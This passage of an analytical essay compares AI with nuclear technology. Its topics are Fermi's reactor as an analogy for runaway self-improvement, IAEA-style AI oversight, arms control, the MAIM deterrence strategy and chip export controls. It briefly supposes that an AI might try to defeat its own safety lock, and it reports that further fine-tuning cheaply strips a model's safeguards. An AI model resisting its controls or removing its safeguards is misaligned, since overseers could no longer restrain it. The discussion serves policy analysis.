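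The claim is too optimistic about other explosions. In 1954 the United States tested a thermonuclear bomb, Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Nielsen (2026) writes in *Which Future?* that the bomb's designers expected 6 megatons and got 15, and that the fallout killed many people, though the number is disputed, and seriously affected more than a thousand who were exposed to it. Bikini still has no permanent community more than seventy years later.

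A large nuclear war would be worse in kind. Climate models suggest that smoke from burning cities could dim the sun for years and ruin harvests in countries that no bomb had hit. Scientists disagree about how much smoke would rise high enough to do this. If the higher estimates are right, famine could kill more people than the explosions, and few societies would be able to clean up afterward.

### Weapons first, electricity second

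Fermi's team started the first reactor in Chicago on 2 December 1942. It produced no electricity, and the large reactors that followed had a military purpose. Voices of the Manhattan Project describes the first of these, which engineers built at Hanford, Washington, to turn uranium-238 into plutonium. Hanford's plutonium went into the bomb that destroyed Nagasaki.

According to Idaho National Laboratory, a reactor first generated a usable amount of electricity on 20 December 1951, when it lit four light bulbs. The next day it lit the whole building. This was more than six years after fission bombs destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

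People had thought of power stations from the start. The Paris group cared more about energy than bombs in 1939, and the US Navy wanted an engine that would let submarines stay underwater indefinitely. Private companies were less interested. Union Carbide refused to lend Szilard $2,000 worth of graphite for his experiments, and the Radio Corporation of America declined to patent a reactor.

The sequence Barrat gave for fission, promise first and weapon second, fits AI better than it fits fission. Companies led AI's development and consumer products came first, although the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, had funded AI for decades. Barrat told Smithsonian magazine that many AI developers had DARPA contracts and avoided raising risks they considered political. By 2026 he was describing the use of advanced AI to select targets in Gaza and Iran.

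The order affects how governments can respond. The US government controlled the country's reactors and bomb material before any company had customers for nuclear power, whereas AI companies had customers, investors and lobbyists before most governments had rules for them. Barrat told WXXI that AI needs an equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which he said must approve a power plant before anyone can build it. In fact, national regulators license plants, and the IAEA's inspectors check that governments are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. The proposal he gave Smithsonian magazine earlier, for an agency working in partnership with corporations, took more account of who was building AI.

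## How others have compared AI to nuclear technology, and the criticism

Barrat is one of many people who compare AI to nuclear technology. According to the Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw*, experts and government officials regularly liken superintelligence to the birth of nuclear weapons. Some comparisons are about the chain reaction, while others are about the number of people who could die, the inspections that keep track of uranium, or the stand-off between nuclear powers. A good objection to one may not apply to the others.

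### The chain reaction

Five years before *Our Final Invention*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky used the first nuclear reactor to explain how AI could improve slowly for decades and then very fast. His account is in a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). If a reaction starts with *N*₀ neutrons, the number after *n* generations is

*N* = *N*₀ × *k*ⁿ

where *k* is again the average number of neutrons from each split that cause another split.

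Enrico Fermi's team built the reactor by stacking layers of graphite and uranium, and Fermi calculated that *k* would reach 1 between layers 56 and 57. On the day of the test he had the last control rod withdrawn in steps. After each step the radiation rose and levelled off, until a final step of twelve inches raised *k* to 1.0006. A generation lasted about a tenth of a second, so the radiation doubled every two minutes, or 1,200 generations (1.0006¹²⁰⁰ ≈ 2). A *k* of 0.9994 would have halved the number of neutrons every two minutes.

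Yudkowsky concluded that the speed of research is a poor guide to the speed of what it produces. Physicists took years to build the reactor, but once it worked, it ran on the timescale of nuclear reactions. He also thought AI might have a similar threshold. If each improvement an AI makes to itself leads to an average of *k* further improvements, the process dies out at *k* = 0.9994 but keeps growing at *k* = 1.0006. Even at 0.9994, the effect would be large, because the total number of improvements would be 1/(1 − *k*), or nearly 1,700, for every one at the start.

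The speed of growth also depends on how long a generation lasts. A savings account that pays 2 percent a year has a *k* of 1.02, well above that of Fermi's reactor, but its balance takes 35 years to double. If an AI needed a week to make and test each round of improvements, the pace of improvement would take more than twenty years to double at a *k* of 1.0006.

The comparison is also weak because *k* would change as an AI improved itself. In a reactor, the uranium and graphite set *k*, and under Fermi's conditions the neutrons multiplied without changing it much. In a self-improving AI, the growing ability also produces the next improvement, so *k* could rise as the AI became a better designer, or fall as the easy improvements ran out. Yudkowsky himself treated the returns on "cognitive reinvestment" as an open question in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). The reactor shows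 how steady work could lead to sudden growth if *k* passed 1, but it gives no reason to think that AI's *k* would do so. Barrat's Busy Child scenario doesn't give one either, because its 3 percent figure is invented.

In a 2016 talk, published on Idle Words as *Superintelligence*, the programmer Maciej Ceglowski used nuclear history to argue against the idea of an intelligence explosion. He began by describing how physicists asked, before the first bomb test in 1945, whether it could set the atmosphere on fire. Two nitrogen nuclei can fuse and release 17.7 million electronvolts, and if that energy made enough other nuclei fuse, the fire would spread. The physicists calculated a satisfactory margin of safety. Ceglowski says they could trust the answer because the laws governing nuclear reactions were "straightforward and fairly well understood".

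He then listed the premises behind the fear of superintelligence, including that an AI would want to improve itself and could do so at computer speed. He left the contrast with 1945 implicit, but it is fair, because nobody has laws of intelligence from which to calculate whether a machine's self-improvement would run away.

Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares agree that people lack this understanding, and they treat that as a reason to stop. In *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they point out that Fermi's reactor stood under a university sports ground in a major city, with no containment building. They say it was safe because Fermi knew in advance how it would behave, and knew he had to keep *k* from getting about 0.65 percent above 1. Past that point the reaction no longer depends on the small share of neutrons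 that arrive seconds late, so it would have grown too fast for anyone to control. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that experts can be wrong even about nuclear physics. The designers of the Castle Bravo bomb wrongly expected one form of lithium in it to be inert.

The lack of a theory counts against confident predictions of disaster as well as confident reassurance. A 2025 essay in UnHerd calls the present "a Thirties moment" because a layperson in 1933 could not judge whether Soddy or Rutherford was right about atomic energy, and a layperson now cannot judge between leading AI researchers. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio warn of extinction, while Yann LeCun calls the idea "preposterously ridiculous". The writer expects humanity to survive but concludes that anyone who is genuinely unsure should be scared.

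That is partly reasonable. But someone can be unsure whether a disaster will happen when the chance is one in three or one in ten thousand, and these chances justify very different precautions. Disagreement among experts does not show which figure is closer.

### The scale of the danger

In August 2014 Elon Musk recommended Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* on Twitter and wrote that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. His remark compares how much harm each technology could do, so it does not depend on the two working in similar ways.

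Jacob Stern's Atlantic essay, *AI Is Like … Nuclear Weapons?* (2023), calls AI "beyond comparison". The nuclear comparison could understate the danger, because a warhead is dangerous only through what people do with it, whereas an AI system might itself be the threat. This objection, which separates misuse from loss of control, is only as strong as the case that AI systems will pursue goals of their own. If they don't, the comparison may well exaggerate the danger, since AI has never destroyed a city, as nuclear weapons have done twice.

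In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published the best-known statement of this kind, a single sentence signed by hundreds of researchers and executives. It states that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority alongside other societal-scale ...".

A year later, CISAC, a security centre at Stanford University, published *Today's AI Threat*. It calls equating AI with the immediate effects of a nuclear attack "a misleadingly simple analogy" and warns that doing so could revive the all-or-nothing thinking of the arms race. The subtitle describes today's threat as more like nuclear winter, in which the harm builds up after the explosions and reaches countries far from them.

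The warning about all-or-nothing thinking is useful, but the 2023 sentence compares the two threats only by importance. It puts pandemics on the same list without implying that they work like nuclear weapons. Its weakness is that it gives no reason for the ranking, so readers have to rely on the signatories' judgement.

### An international agency for AI

Eight days before that statement, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever proposed "something like an IAEA" for superintelligence. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) dates from 1957. Governments set it up in response to "deep fears and expectations" about nuclear technology, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI's Altman Wants International Body Akin To Nuclear Watchdog IAEA*.

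The Agency's best-known job is to check that countries without nuclear weapons do not secretly make them. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which came into force in 1970, those countries must declare their nuclear material. The Agency's inspectors then measure the material, compare it with the country's records and install cameras and seals to show whether anyone has moved it. If the figures don't match, the Agency's board can report the country to the UN Security Council. The Agency also promotes civilian nuclear technology and publishes safety standards.

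The International Atomic Energy Agency does not license power stations, although Barrat supposed it did. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses them. Klyman and Piliero (2024) mention in *AI and the A-bomb*, an article for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, that Altman has also proposed an AI version of that commission.

OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) proposes a body that would inspect and audit AI projects, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does with nuclear ones. It would also act like a licensing regulator, testing systems against safety standards and restricting how companies deploy them. It would cover only projects above a certain level of capability or computing power, and tracking computing power and energy use would help it find them. Companies would first adopt some of the rules voluntarily, and individual countries would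 follow.

An AI agency would require much more from powerful countries than the IAEA does. The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises five nuclear-weapon states, including the United States and China, and they do not have to open their arsenals to the IAEA. Its inspections mainly stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons. But the companies closest to superintelligence are in the United States and China, so an AI agency would have to inspect the countries that the nuclear system treats most lightly.

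OpenAI also argued that stopping superintelligence altogether would be very hard, because it would require something like global surveillance, which might still fail. An agency enforcing a limit would face a milder form of this problem, since it would have to find anyone secretly exceeding the limit. It could probably do so while the most capable systems needed enormous data centres. But OpenAI said in the same document that building superintelligence gets cheaper every year, which would make the agency's task harder.

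Noema's *An ‘Oppenheimer Moment’ For The Progenitors Of AI* compares Sam Altman to J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos. After the war, Oppenheimer wanted the United States to work with its adversaries to control nuclear weapons, and his opponents cast him as a Communist sympathiser. Altman called for cooperation with Chinese scientists in June 2023, and the essay raises the question of how long he could keep doing so in a similar political climate.

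### Whether arms control carries over

Inspectors can control nuclear material partly because they can measure it. Most power stations use uranium fuel with 3 to 5 percent uranium-235, while bomb makers want about 90 percent. Klyman and Piliero argue that no such line separates peaceful AI from harmful AI, because a system that helps scientists find new drugs could also help a terrorist make a nerve toxin.

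They overstate how clearly peaceful nuclear technology can be separated from military nuclear technology. They say that reprocessing plutonium has no peaceful purpose, but France reprocesses used fuel to make new fuel for its power stations. The centrifuges that enrich uranium for a reactor can also enrich it for a bomb. Their main point still holds, since an inspector can at least test a uranium sample, and it implies that "dual-use" describes AI even better than it describes fission.

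Governments have had trouble maintaining arms control even for nuclear weapons. *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, a paper from the Finnish Institute of International Affairs, examines whether the lessons of nuclear arms control would transfer to AI or whether the comparison is a "false equivalence". It describes global arms control as at a low point. In 2023 Russia suspended its participation in New START, the last treaty limiting the American and Russian arsenals, and withdrew its ratification of the nuclear test ban treaty, which the United States has never ratified.

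Klyman and Piliero would rather limit what countries do with AI than who has it. They cite the US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement, which requires each navy to warn the other of dangerous manoeuvres, and suggest governments could give similar warnings before large training runs. They also cite the 2015 pledge by Presidents Obama and Xi not to steal intellectual property by hacking. That example is less encouraging than they suggest, because by 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the pledge.

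Rivals might also share safety technology. According to Klyman and Piliero, the United States gave the Soviet Union the technology behind permissive action links, coded locks that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. Jason Matheny, a former White House official, has called for an AI equivalent that each country would want its competitors to have.

A lock on a bomb only has to keep people out, but a lock on an AI system might also have to withstand the system's own attempts to open it. Misuse is a problem too. Klyman and Piliero say that people can cheaply remove a model's safeguards by training it a little further. They could do this to any model they had downloaded.

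### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, bases its strategy on the nuclear comparison. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They named their central idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) after mutual assured destruction (MAD).

Hendrycks and colleagues reason that any country racing to build superintelligence threatens the others, because it could lose control of the system and endanger everyone, or keep control and possibly dominate its rivals. Those rivals therefore have a reason to sabotage the project first, by spoiling the training of a model, by cyberattack or, in the extreme case, by bombing a data centre. Each government knows this and holds back. To keep the arrangement stable, they recommend that countries agree in advance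 how they would escalate, place data centres far from cities and let others see what happens inside them.

Barrat had written that the AI race lacked the brakes that MAD gave the Cold War. Sabotage would be such a brake. Under MAD, a government has to respond only after an attack, which is hard to miss. But under MAIM, it has to act before a rival finishes, so it must judge from outside how close the rival is. If it misjudges this, it may lose the race or bomb a harmless project in a country with nuclear weapons. The call for openness about data centres is an attempt to deal with this problem, but a government that expects sabotage has a strong reason to hide its work.

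Hendrycks and colleagues say that MAIM already describes the position of the leading AI powers, but also that several "AI Manhattan Projects" aimed at superintelligence are under way. The threat of sabotage has therefore not stopped the race from starting. They could reply that it is meant to stop the last step to superintelligence. Nobody can check whether it will until a country is about to take that step, when a mistake would do great harm.

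### Chips and uranium

The most public dispute over a nuclear comparison in 2026 was about selling computer chips to China. In January the US government was moving to let Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, sell its H200 processors there. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told Bloomberg that this was "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea" (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’*, 2026).

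Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called comparing graphics processors (GPUs) to atomic bombs "stupid". He said that a billion people have Nvidia GPUs and that he recommends them to his family, but would not recommend an atomic bomb to anybody (Tom's Hardware, *Jensen Huang says comparing GPUs to atomic bombs is stupid*).

Huang is right that a chip is not a weapon and that most people use theirs harmlessly. But Amodei was talking about data-centre processors, and the use of a graphics card in a family computer doesn't show what a government could do with many thousands of H200s. Both men also had money at stake, since Nvidia wants the Chinese market and Anthropic competes with Chinese AI companies.

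Huang does not seem to object to every nuclear comparison. In July, Digitimes, a Taiwanese technology newspaper, published Ho's (2026) *Jensen Huang says sovereign AI development tops nuclear weapons*. "Sovereign AI" means a country's own AI systems and data centres. ABC News' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026) reports that he was still defending the sales on 2 December. At a Senate hearing the next day, Senator Bernie Moreno told him that people could turn Nvidia's chips into weapons to kill Americans, as Gioino (2026) reports in *‘You don't make Uncrustables’*.

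Chips are more like uranium than like a finished bomb. Both are physical inputs with peaceful and military uses, and few countries can process uranium on a large scale. Hendrycks and colleagues compare the two on these grounds and want governments to know where every high-end chip is. Klyman and Piliero reject most of the nuclear analogy but accept this part of it. In 2024 they estimated that the United States and China together had more than two-thirds of the world's computing power for AI.

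Some critics think even this comparison misleads governments. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor treat AI as a general-purpose technology like electricity or the internet, which spreads through the economy over decades. Governments don't prevent the misuse of electricity by deciding which countries may have it. Many more people and organizations also have AI than ever had nuclear technology. Klyman and Piliero report that companies built 51 notable machine-learning models in 2023 and governments built two.

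The two views conflict less than they seem to, because they apply to different stages of AI development. Training the most capable models takes huge numbers of advanced chips, which governments can count and withhold. Once someone publishes a model's files, anyone can copy them, and no government can recall them. Uranium, by contrast, stays scarce after processing, and a country has to possess it to use it.

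Chips also differ from uranium in that people can use them from another country. Chinese companies have rented Nvidia chips in foreign data centres, and members of the US Congress have proposed extending export controls to this remote access.

Export controls on chips can slow the training of new models and limit how many copies a company can run at once, but they don't restrict access to models that are already public. In 2024, Klyman and Piliero wrote that many models only one generation behind the best were free to download. If that remains true, restricting chips delays the spread of a dangerous ability by about one generation of models, unless developers stop releasing models with that ability for download.
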